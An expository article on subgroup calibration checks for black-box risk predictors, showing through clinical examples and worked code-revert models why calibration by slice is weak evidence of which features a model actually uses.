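# Subgroup calibration checks as weak evidence of what a black-box predictor relies on

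## Probability predictors, calibration and feature importance

A subgroup calibration check examines a predictive model from the outside. An analyst takes cases the model has already scored, splits them by a feature, such as a patient's age or the size of a code change, and compares the model's predictions in each group with the actual outcomes. Most analysts do this to find where a model goes wrong. Some also treat the result as evidence of what the model relies on, which is much harder to learn from predictions and outcomes alone.

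### Predictors and test data

A predictor, in this setting, is a model that gives each case a probability that a yes-or-no outcome will occur. Hospitals have predictors for deaths in intensive care and for cancer diagnosis. Language models now do the same job on open-ended questions: in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), each model received the wording of a question from a prediction market, with no other context, and returned a probability. A feature is a measurable characteristic of a case, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. (Clinical papers often use the word "predictor" for a feature, which is worth knowing before opening one.)

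Many predictors are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot, or do not, examine how the predictor gets from one to the other. Complexity is the usual reason for the label, according to *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance. The reason may also be commercial. For example, the vendor of a hospital risk score need not publish how the score works.

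A flexible model can closely fit the cases it learned from and still do badly on new ones, so researchers should judge a predictor on a held-out test set. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for clinical prediction studies, defines test data as data that shares no participants with the data used for training or tuning. A hospital with records of 5,000 discharges might train a model on 4,000 and keep 1,000 for testing. If 200 of those 1,000 patients come back within 30 days, the base rate in the test set, meaning the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 20%.

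### Calibration and the calibration curve

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about one in five such cases should have the event. Formally, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every probability p that the predictor f outputs, where X is the features of a case and Y is its outcome. Suppose the hospital's model gives 500 of the 1,000 held-out patients a 10% chance of coming back, 300 a 20% chance and 200 a 45% chance. If 50, 60 and 90 patients from these groups, respectively, come back, the model is calibrated.

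Torabian and Urner (2024) point out in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability* that a calibrated prediction of 70% means that 70% of all the cases given that prediction will turn out positive, not that 70% of cases with the same or similar features will. With a complex model, the user has no idea which cases received the same prediction, and they may include very different kinds of case.

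To draw a calibration curve, an analyst sorts the test cases into bins by predicted probability and plots each bin as a point, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. A bin of 80 patients with an average prediction of 24%, of whom 20 come back, is plotted at (24%, 25%). Predictions match the observed share for points on the diagonal, are too high for points below it, and are too low for points above it. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces the format to a 1920 table of rain forecasts, which already had ten bins.

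How well calibrated a model looks can depend on the choice of bins. The two standard options, described in *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* (2021), are bins of equal width and bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. With either option, more bins give finer resolution but noisier points. In the bin of 80 patients above, the standard error of the observed rate is about five percentage points; with 20 patients it would be nearly ten. Xenopoulos and colleagues show a model that looks well calibrated with equal-count bins but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with equal-width bins. They also warn that predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out within a single bin.

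Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe calibration at several levels of strictness. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the observed base rate. A calibration curve tests whether predicted and observed rates agree at each level of predicted risk. The strictest version requires agreement for every combination of feature values, which they consider practically unachievable. Separate curves for subgroups are a stricter test than one curve for all cases, but less strict than this ideal.

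### Ranking skill and the Brier score

A predictor can be calibrated but useless. If 20% of 1,000 patients come back, a forecast that gives every patient a 20% chance of coming back is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't identify the patients at higher risk. It lacks ranking skill, also called discrimination. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half.

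There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one patient who came back and one who did not. The hospital's model gives the patient who came back a higher prediction in 89,100 pairs and gives both patients the same prediction in 46,800. Its AUC is (89,100 + 46,800 / 2) / 160,000, or about 0.70. A constant forecast ties on every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. In their worked example, the ADNEX model estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. It ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.91, but gave most of them too low a risk. The number of malignant tumours was 23% higher than the sum of its probabilities.

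The Brier score combines both properties in one number, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, with the outcome coded as 0 or 1: (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the patient does not return and 0.64 if the patient does. Lower is better, but what counts as a good score depends on the base rate. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a constant forecast at the base rate scores the base rate minus its square. That is 0.09 when 10% of cases are positive, 0.16 at 20%, and 0.25 on an evenly balanced test set such as the one in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). A Brier score of 0.12 is therefore worse than the constant forecast when 10% of cases are positive, but better than it at 20% or 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* accounts for this by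 comparing each model with the base rate within each category of question.

Three forecasts for the same 1,000 patients show how the measures differ:

| Forecast | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% or 45%, by risk group | Yes | 0.70 | 0.143 |
| The same, with every probability halved | No | 0.70 | 0.157 |
| 20% for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.160 |

Every probability in the halved forecast is half what it should be, yet the forecast still gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant, because its skill at ranking cases outweighs this error. Hoessly lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as a common misconception. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes the same point about forecasting agents and therefore reports calibration error separately, measured as the gap between predicted and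 observed rates over ten equal-width bins.

Calibration does not show that a predictor has made full use of its features. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor from a given set of features is always calibrated, but other predictors can be calibrated too.

### An expert, a black box and three tests

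Suppose a software company has a predictor that estimates the probability that someone will later revert a code change, meaning undo it after it has been merged. A senior engineer expects changes to core code to go wrong more often than other changes. An expectation about which features matter, and in which direction, is a domain intuition. The engineer wants to know whether the predictor uses what an experienced colleague would use, but it is a black box. The engineer can see only a list of past changes with their features, predictions and outcomes. Can the engineer easily test the intuition from that list, and how strong would the evidence be?

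Three obvious methods to try are slicing, ablation and retraining. Slicing splits the test cases by the feature and compares predicted with observed rates in each slice. Ablation removes, shuffles or edits the feature in the existing model's inputs and measures how the model's output or accuracy changes. Retraining trains a new model without the feature and measures how much less accurate it is than the original.

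Ablation and retraining are feature importance methods. The methods that Burk and colleagues cover all remove the information in a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model from its importance to a learning procedure, which usually requires training new models to measure. Slicing measures how well the predictions fit the outcomes in one part of the data without removing any information, so any conclusion about what the model uses needs further argument.

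Slicing has the advantage of needing only three columns of data: the feature, the prediction and the outcome. Ablation requires running the model on altered inputs, and retraining requires the training data, the training procedure and computing time. An outsider examining a vendor's score will often have only the three columns. Modenesi and colleagues designed their audit for that situation, using features, outcomes and fixed predictions without access to model internals.

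### Where analysts already slice

Checking a model's performance by subgroup is routine in clinical validation. Collins and colleagues ask for performance estimates with confidence intervals in key subgroups, and Van Calster and colleagues suggest calibration plots for subgroups defined by variables "that may or may not be used as predictors in the model". *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of risk models for heart transplantation, checked calibration by sex and by race or ethnic group, although neither was among the 22 inputs of its models. It calls this "an audit of an attribute the model never saw". An analyst can define subgroups by anything in the records, and a model may do well or badly on a subgroup defined by a feature it never received, so the result alone doesn't show whether the model uses that feature.

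The one exception in that study was IMPACT, an older score whose published formula includes both sex and race. It was also the only original model flagged for a difference in calibration between groups, and it was flagged for both attributes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models were well calibrated on the features they use. The evidence is weak, though, because only three of 112 uncorrected tests were significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

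The other main use of subgroup checks is in fairness audits, where researchers call them disaggregated evaluation and commonly take a difference in performance between groups as evidence of unfairness. Pfohl and colleagues object that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ, so the difference alone is poor evidence. Modenesi and colleagues instead searched for sets of similar cases on which a score is too high or too low on average. They applied the search to APACHE IVa, a mortality score for intensive care. In a low-risk set that held half of the stays with a prediction, predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate.

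In industry, the aim is often to correct the predictions. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds regions of the data where a model's probabilities are miscalibrated and corrects them. Meta runs it on hundreds of production models. For this purpose, it hardly matters why a region is miscalibrated or which features the original model was using.

Calibrate, an interactive tool built by Xenopoulos and colleagues, comes closer to interpretation. It runs in a data scientist's notebook and lets the user drag across part of a feature's range to get a calibration curve for the cases in that part. Before building it, the team interviewed four practitioners, who all described subgroup analysis as routine and reliant on domain knowledge. One used it to "sanity check" a model on broad subgroups, especially those likely to be hard to predict. The immediate purpose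 was still to find errors, but many of the practitioners responded to a miscalibrated subgroup by looking for features to add, and one would ask "what features am I missing?"

Xenopoulos and colleagues apply that reasoning to records of defendants from Broward County. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression to predict reoffending from sex, type of charge and prior offences, leaving out age. Across all defendants, the models looked well calibrated, except for the random forest at its extremes. For defendants aged 45 and over, all three systematically overestimated the probability of reoffending. When age was added as an input, calibration for this group improved, with no large change in accuracy. The analysts knew that the original models had no access to age, so they had good reason to attribute the miscalibration to its omission. The engineer with the black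 box does not know what the model relies on, and has to infer it from whether such miscalibration appears.

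## How the check is carried out

The arithmetic is simple because there are only three columns of data, but choices such as where to cut the feature and how many slices to try can determine the result. The engineer should therefore make these choices before looking at any outcomes.

### From an intuition to a test

Besides worrying about core code, the engineer expects large changes to go wrong more often than small ones, and suspects that the predictor relies on size. The engineer can't test this suspicion as stated, because none of the three columns shows what the predictor relies on. A testable version is that the average prediction is higher for large changes than for small ones, and that predicted and observed rates agree in both slices.

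The engineer should also write down what result would count against the intuition. Here, that would be similar average predictions for large and small changes despite different revert rates, which would make predictions too low for large changes and too high for small ones. Without such a note, it is easy to read almost any result as support. For example, if predictions were too high for large changes, someone could still say that the predictor relies on size, but too heavily.

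The engineer then divides the cases into slices. A natural cut-off is the median number of changed lines, which gives two slices of equal size. Finer slices would show more detail but leave fewer cases in each. The engineer should choose the cut-offs in advance, because someone who tries ten and reports the most convincing one has run ten tests, and the best result may be due to chance.

The cases must be held out from training, and their outcomes must be complete, which rules out changes merged too recently for problems to have appeared. The predictions also must not have influenced the outcomes. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe this problem in hospitals. If doctors give an effective treatment to patients with a high predicted risk, fewer of those patients die, and a good model appears to overestimate risk.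 Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate what would have happened to each patient without the treatment. The engineer would face the same problem if reviewers already used the predictor to choose which changes to examine closely.

For each slice, the engineer then computes the average prediction, the observed revert rate and the gap between them. Neher and Wolfson write this gap as δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z], where Y is the outcome, ŝ the prediction and z the value of the feature that defines the slice. A positive gap means the predictions are too low on average. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, the engineer also draws a calibration curve for each slice, with an interval around each observed rate. Many analysts also record the top-decile positive rate (the share of positives among the tenth of cases with the highest scores), but it raises separate questions.

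### Model A on 10,000 code changes

Suppose the list holds 10,000 changes, 5,000 large and 5,000 small. Of the large changes, 80% touch core code, compared with 20% of the small ones. New authors write 20% of the changes, regardless of size or whether the change touches core code. The revert rate depends only on the author and on whether the change touches core code:

- 50% for core changes by new authors
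- 25% for core changes by experienced authors
- 20% for non-core changes by new authors
- 7.5% for non-core changes by experienced authors

Model A reads these two features and predicts these rates. Model B, introduced later, reads size instead of core code. For simplicity, the observed counts below match the rates exactly.

| Model A's prediction | Type of change | Large: cases | Large: reverted | Small: cases | Small: reverted |
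|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Core, new author | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 25% | Core, experienced author | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 20% | Non-core, new author | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| 7.5% | Non-core, experienced author | 800 | 60 | 3,200 | 240 |
| All | | 5,000 | 1,300 (26%) | 5,000 | 700 (14%) |

Model A's results match everything the engineer predicted. Its average prediction is 26% for large changes and 14% for small ones, the same as the base rates, and all eight bins lie exactly on the diagonal. The engineer would probably report that the predictor relies on size.

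But Model A does not use size, so doubling the length of a change while keeping everything else the same would not alter the model's prediction. Large changes get higher predictions on average because most of them touch core code. Within each row of the table, size makes no difference to the revert rate, so ignoring it does not make Model A's predictions worse.

A predictor that uses only whether the author is new would have failed the test. If it is calibrated over all 10,000 changes, it gives 35% to changes by new authors and 16.25% to the rest. New authors write a fifth of the changes in each slice, so its average prediction is 20% for both large and small changes. That is six percentage points too low for large changes and six too high for small ones. The engineer had listed this result as counting against the intuition. The check can rule out a predictor that has no information related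 to size, but it can't show whether a predictor that passes got its information from size itself.

### Sampling error

In a real sample, the observed rates would scatter around the true ones. For n cases with a true rate of p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give an observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of p. The bin for small core changes by new authors has 200 cases and a revert rate of 50%, which gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the observed rate could easily be off by 7 points in either direction. If the engineer had 1,000 changes instead of 10,000, the same bin would hold 20 cases and the margin would be about 22 points, so an observed rate from 28% to 72% would be unsurprising.

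The figures for whole slices are much more reliable. With 5,000 cases in each slice, the margins of error are about 1.2 points for large changes and 1 point for small ones, so chance is very unlikely to have produced the 12-point difference between the slices.

Small slices are a particular problem when analysts use the check to judge what a model relies on, because analysts count agreement between predicted and observed rates as support. Smaller slices have wider intervals, which make agreement easier to find. Suppose the engineer had only 50 large changes and the predictor used only whether the author is new. The predictor's six-point error would be significant at the 5% level only about one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the engineer would need roughly 350 large changes.

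Published work often reports much smaller slices than this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, a test of language models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five models tested, accuracy by category is 50% in economics (four questions), 100% on social questions (three questions) and 0% in science and technology (one question). The usual standard error formula is useless for the last two, because it gives zero when the answers are all right or all wrong. An exact binomial interval runs from 7% to 93% for economics, from 29% to 100% for social questions, and from 0% to 97.5% for science and technology. Nel nevertheless names science and technology as an area where models struggle, but one question is not enough to support that claim.

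A bin with few questions can still be informative if the error is large enough. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability of at least 90% on 20 questions, with an average of 94.6%, but only 14 turned out as predicted. If the model were calibrated, the standard error would be about 5 points, so a gap of 25 points is far too large to be chance. The bin from 60% to 70% has 29 questions and a gap of 8 points, which is less than one standard error. The table reports both gaps without intervals, so readers have to work out which one to take seriously.

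Neher and Wolfson studied how many cases a subgroup needs, using records of 30,510 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial. They fitted six models of 30-day mortality on 20% of the patients, used another 60% to search for subgroups with poor predictions, and measured the same subgroups again in the remaining 20%. They settled on a minimum of 50 patients per subgroup as a compromise, since a higher minimum discards more subgroups and a lower one lets in gaps that don't reappear in new data. But with 50 cases, the margin is still 14 points at a rate of 50%, and 8 points at 10%. Fifty cases may be enough for a search that looks for large errors and then checks them on new patients, but they are too few for the engineer, who wants to rule out an error of six points.

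Sometimes the data does not allow even 50. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined melanoma classifiers on 603 skin images. Only 46 came from patients with the lightest skin type, and only 22 from patients with type IV, a darker one. Three of those 22 images showed melanomas, so the exact confidence interval for the base rate alone runs from 3% to 35%.

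### Many slices

Testing more slices makes a false alarm more likely. If an analyst tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level and the predictor is perfectly calibrated in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, gives a similar warning about the bins of a single calibration curve, noting that if each of a hundred bins has a 95% interval, about five of the intervals will probably miss the true value.

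The simplest correction, known as Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 slices, the analyst would test each one at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back below 5%. But the correction widens the intervals, which makes real errors easier to miss. For 200 cases at a rate of 50%, the margin grows from 7 points to nearly 11.

This correction only works if the analyst counts every slice they looked at, including those left out of the report. If the analyst chose a slice because of a pattern in the data, it is safer to measure the gap again on fresh cases, as Neher and Wolfson did. They call the gaps from their search exploratory for this reason, even though they applied a Bonferroni correction during the search.

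### Cumulative plots

Calibration curves also depend on the choice of bins. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) object that this choice lets an analyst "fudge results", deliberately or not. They also prove that if bins narrow as data accumulates, so that each holds about the same number of cases, the average calibration error does not shrink to zero even for a perfectly calibrated predictor. With 20 cases per bin and rates near 50%, chance alone produces an average gap of about nine percentage points.

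The alternative is a plot of cumulative differences, which needs no bins. Tygert constructs it as follows, here for the cases in one slice:

1. Sort the n cases from the lowest prediction to the highest, putting ties in random order.
2. Subtract each prediction from its outcome. With a prediction of 25%, a reverted change contributes +0.75 and any other change contributes −0.25.
3. Keep a running total and divide it by n, which gives Cₖ = (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ), summed over the first k cases.
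4. Plot Cₖ against k/n, the fraction of cases counted so far.

The slope of the curve over any stretch is the average gap between observed and predicted rates in that stretch. A flat curve indicates good calibration, a rising curve indicates that predictions are too low, and a falling curve indicates that they are too high. The curve's height at the right-hand end is the average gap for the whole slice.

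Even with perfect calibration, the curve fluctuates randomly, on a scale of σ = √(Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))/n, which Tygert marks on the plot with a small triangle at the origin. An analyst can summarise the curve by its range (the highest point minus the lowest), also called the Kuiper statistic. In large samples from a calibrated predictor, the range averages about 1.6σ, according to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, so a much larger value suggests miscalibration.

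For Model A and the 5,000 large changes, σ is 0.6 percentage points, and chance would typically give a range of about one point. The predictor that reads only whether the author is new has a curve that climbs steadily through the 4,000 changes by experienced authors, where its predictions are 5.25 points too low, and then more steeply through the 1,000 changes by new authors, where they are 9 points too low. The curve ends six points above zero, so its range is almost 11σ.

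The plot also shows errors that cancel out in an average. Suppose another predictor gives 24% for large changes by experienced authors and 34% for those by new authors. Its average for large changes is 26%, exactly the observed rate, so comparing averages would not reveal an error. But the true rates are 21.5% and 44%. The curve falls to two points below zero, then climbs back, and its range is about 3.2σ, twice the average range for a calibrated predictor.

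Tygert compared the two kinds of plot on simulated data with known errors. With 1,000 or 10,000 cases, both worked well in the simplest simulation. With 100 cases, the binned plots were hard to trust, but the cumulative plot still showed roughly the right error for predictions below 20% and above 80%, and showed there was too little data to judge the range between. Chance often makes a cumulative curve seem to drift for short stretches, so only long, steep stretches are good evidence. Tygert concedes that the choice between the plots may come down to preference. A cumulative plot is more useful for predictors whose outputs vary continuously than for Model A, where it adds little because the model outputs only four different probabilities and the bins are obvious.

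If a predictor's probabilities are too high everywhere, they will be too high in every slice, so finding this in one slice is not evidence about size in particular. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) therefore uses a variant that replaces the prediction in step 2 with the average outcome of all cases that have nearly the same score. The slope then shows how far the slice differs from the population at equal scores. In one simulation, a slice of 5,000 cases had a higher success rate than the full population of 50,000 at most scores, but not in a narrow band around 0.25. Calibration curves with 10 bins smoothed out the band, and with 50 bins it was hard to tell from noise, but the cumulative plot showed it clearly.

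Searching through many slices is still a problem when the check avoids bins. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which California households have a tablet computer, and generated up to 1,000 slices, some with as few as ten households. Recalibrating the model cut the Kuiper range for all households from 0.057 to 0.004, but the largest range in any slice rose from 0.41 to 0.53 because the maximum mostly reflected noise in the smallest slices. When they scaled each slice's range by its own σ before taking the maximum, the result fell from 0.057 to 0.017, in line with the real improvement.

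Guy and colleagues suggest excluding slices with fewer than ten cases. That minimum is reasonable for their method, where the scaling stops small slices from dominating, but it is too low for a slice that an analyst wants to interpret by itself. With ten cases and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is 31 percentage points.

### Testing for any badly calibrated subgroup

All of these methods require someone to supply the slices, and a predictor may fail on a combination of features that nobody thought to try. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, test whether there is any subgroup at all in which the predictions are off by more than a chosen tolerance, δ. To look for predictions that are too low, the analyst proceeds as follows:

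1. Split the held-out cases into two parts.
2. On one part, train several models to predict the residual (the outcome minus the prediction) from the features of the case.
3. Use each residual model to sort the other part, from the largest predicted residual to the smallest.
4. Go down each sorted list, adding up (y − p − δ) multiplied by the predicted residual, for as long as the predicted residual is positive. The test statistic is the highest point that any of these running totals reaches, divided by the number of cases in this part.
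5. Draw artificial outcomes for the same cases as if the true probability were p + δ, find the highest point again, and repeat many times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that a badly calibrated subgroup exists.

If a residual model picks out a real subgroup, its members come first in the list, so the total climbs quickly and then levels off or falls after the last of them. An early peak therefore indicates a small subgroup, and a late one indicates a widespread problem. Each simulation repeats the search over all the residual models and stopping points, so the threshold already accounts for the number of combinations tested.

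Suppose the engineer's list also records whether each change touches core code, and the engineer applies the test with zero tolerance to the predictor that uses only whether the author is new. The residual models should detect that its predictions are too low for core changes, which are half of all cases, so the total would climb through roughly the first half of the list. Model A predicts the true rate for every combination of features, so the test would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

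Feng and colleagues tried the test on a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, using between 2,000 and 8,000 patients and a tolerance of five percentage points. They found that its predictions were too high for a small subgroup. They say that methods for identifying or correcting such subgroups usually need at least tens of thousands of cases, so testing only whether one exists takes much less data. To see what characterised the subgroup, they shuffled each feature in turn and measured how far the test statistic dropped. After the prediction itself, the most important feature was the patient's number of contacts with the hospital. Calibration curves sliced by the top features supported the result, so the test can also be used to choose slices.

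This kind of importance measures how much a feature helps to locate the predictor's errors. Feng and colleagues stress that this is different from how useful the feature is to the predictor. A feature could rank highly because the predictor doesn't use it or uses it badly.

In the melanoma study by Dominique and colleagues, miscalibration by age would have been a poor guide to which of two neural networks received the patient's age as an input. They tested both networks separately, along with the winner of a 2020 melanoma detection challenge, which combines many networks, including these two. They ran 12 tests across two sets of images, looking for both overestimates and underestimates, and every test found miscalibration. The tolerance was zero, so even a trivial error could have counted as miscalibration. Age was the most important feature after the prediction itself in 11 of the 12 tests,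 including all four on the network that did not receive age and three of the four on the network that did.

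## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Whether the engineer is right that Model A relies on size depends on what "relies" means. The model does not use size, but its predictions are higher on average for large changes, and some people would call that reliance.

### Four claims about size

"The model relies on size" can mean any of the following:

1. The model's predictions differ by size on average.
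2. The model reads size: its output changes when size changes and all other inputs stay the same.
3. The model would become less accurate if someone scrambled the sizes in the test cases.
4. A new model trained without size would be less accurate.

Slicing tests the claim about averages directly. The engineer compares E[f(X) | large] with E[f(X) | small], which doesn't require the outcomes. The difference between these averages depends on the data as well as the model. If core changes were no larger than other changes, Model A's average would be 20% for both sizes, although the model would be the same.

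Whether a model uses the size of a change depends on the model alone. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines the opposite case: a model f ignores feature j if some function g of the other features gives f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x. We can test for use of size by editing the size of a change and checking whether the prediction moves. If it moves even once, the model uses size, but a prediction that stays the same proves much less, because the model might use size only in some cases, such as changes by new authors.

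To test the claim about scrambling, an analyst shuffles the sizes across test cases and measures the loss of accuracy. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines this loss as E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where L is a measure of error, such as squared error, and X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature. Shuffling can't affect a model that ignores size, so a loss of accuracy implies that the model uses it. But a model can also use a feature and lose no accuracy when that feature is shuffled. Suppose a predictor adds two points to its forecast for every change merged on a Monday, and the day of the week is unrelated to everything else. The predictor uses the day, but shuffling the days would not make it less accurate on average, because the two points were already noise.

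Shuffling a feature can also reduce a model's accuracy when the feature is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two identical features, x₁ and x₂, and a model that predicts x₁ − x₂. In the real data the prediction is always zero. Shuffling x₁ makes the two features differ, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 3. This model uses x₁ and does worse when x₁ is shuffled, but its predictions never vary with x₁ in the real data, and a new model trained without x₁ would do no worse.

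Raskutti and colleagues define a feature's importance under retraining as the lowest expected error achievable without the feature minus the lowest achievable with it. This difference is zero whenever the other features supply the same information, whether or not the existing model uses the feature. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls a feature's importance to one fixed model "model reliance" and its importance to a learning procedure "algorithm reliance".

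Shuffling and retraining can give different measures of feature importance on ordinary data. Ewald and colleagues applied both methods to a random forest trained to predict daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records. Both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but in different orders. Burk and colleagues explain that such scores measure reliance under one particular intervention, such as shuffling or refitting, so they should not be treated as measures of statistical dependence in general.

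These claims about the predictor are also easy to confuse with a causal claim about software, that making a change larger makes a revert more likely. The causal claim is false in the running example, because size has no effect of its own.

### Model B

Model B reads size and whether the author is new, but not whether the change touches core code. Its predictions are:

- 44% for large changes by new authors
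- 21.5% for large changes by experienced authors
- 26% for small changes by new authors
- 11% for small changes by experienced authors

These are the true revert rates for each combination. For example, 80% of large changes touch core code, so the rate for large changes by new authors is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%.

Model B gets the same result as Model A when changes are grouped by size. Its average prediction is 26% for large changes and 14% for small ones, and it is calibrated in both groups. Of the 1,000 large changes by new authors, for example, 440 end in a revert. An engineer who looked only at averages and calibration by size would conclude that both models use size, when only one does.

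If the list also records whether each change touches core code, the engineer can slice by that instead:

| | Core changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed revert rate | 30% | 10% |
| Model A, average prediction | 30% | 10% |
| Model B, average prediction | 23.6% | 16.4% |

Each slice holds 5,000 changes, so Model B's error of 6.4 points on core changes is about ten standard errors, which is easily enough to separate the models. Model B can't see which changes are core, but it gives them higher predictions because size is a proxy for core code. Those predictions are still too low.

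The four claims about size come out as follows:

| Claim | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions differ by size on average | Slicing | True | True |
| The model reads size | Editing size | False | True |
| Scrambling size would reduce accuracy | Shuffling size | False | True |
| A model trained without size would do worse | Retraining | Only if core code is unavailable | Only if core code is unavailable |

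The last row is the same for both because it concerns a new model.

### Twin models

The engineer could tell Models A and B apart because some large changes don't touch core code and some small ones do. Now suppose the company's software attaches a "protected" label to every change that touches core code, and to no others. A third model reads this label where Model A reads core code, and is otherwise identical to Model A. These two models make the same prediction for every change, so no slice check can tell them apart.

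1. A slice check uses only the prediction, the outcome and the slicing feature. Even with unlimited data, it can reveal nothing beyond the joint distribution of these three.
2. The twins give the same prediction in every case, so they share this joint distribution, whatever feature the engineer slices by.
3. Any statistic computed from the same joint distribution has the same value. This covers averages, calibration curves, cumulative plots and the top-decile positive rate.
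4. Therefore no slice check can tell the twins apart, although one reads the label and the other does not.

The least realistic premise is that the twins always agree, but features that nearly coincide cause almost as much trouble. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 core changes lack the label. The label-reading twin gives them an average prediction of 10%, when about 30% end in a revert. This lowers its average prediction for all core changes by only 0.2 points, well within the standard error of 0.65. Slicing by core code and label together would isolate the 50 changes and reveal the 20-point gap, but the engineer would have to suspect the label already or search through many combinations.

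A model can also use both features, as in Raskutti and colleagues' example of a model that averages two identical features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes measuring the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that perform well. For the label, the lowest is zero, because Model A ignores the label and is as accurate as any model could be on this data.

Retraining doesn't separate the twin features either. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that retraining can assign zero importance to both features, whatever their weights, because either can replace the other. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) exclude the problem by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, which they call standard, and suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand.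 That is reasonable when building a model, but the engineer can't filter the inputs of a predictor that someone else has already trained.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, prove a related result that does not need duplicate features. They call a test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the score, the outcome and a protected attribute such as race. They construct two imaginary populations. In one, the best score is the attribute, coded as +1 or −1, plus a second feature, such as driving record. In the other, the best score is a single feature, such as income, which is correlated with the attribute. Score, outcome and attribute have exactly the same joint distribution in both populations, so someone with only those three columns cannot tell whether the score uses the attribute. Converting the score R to a probability,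 1/(1 + e^(−2R)), gives a prediction that is calibrated within each group in both populations.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but more access would. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, distinguish four levels of access for an auditor, who may see:

- only cases and outcomes
- the predictions for those cases as well
- the predictor's output on any case the auditor submits
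- the predictor's code

Dwork and colleagues study tests that try to tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the predictor's probabilities. When auditors see only past predictions, passing these tests is essentially equivalent to being calibrated within a corresponding collection of subgroups. An auditor who can submit cases could distinguish the twin predictors by submitting one core change with its label removed. Dwork and colleagues argue from computational complexity that auditors should be able to query the predictor as well as see its past predictions.

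### Whether the difference matters

If the company only wants forecasts and the label will always match core code, it doesn't matter which of the two models it has, because they will always make the same predictions. But the match depends on company software, which someone could change. If the company stopped using the label, the twin that reads it would treat every change as non-core. Its average prediction for core changes would fall from 30% to 10%, while 30% of them would still end in a revert. Model A's predictions would stay the same. The earlier slice checks would not have revealed this risk, because both models passed them all.

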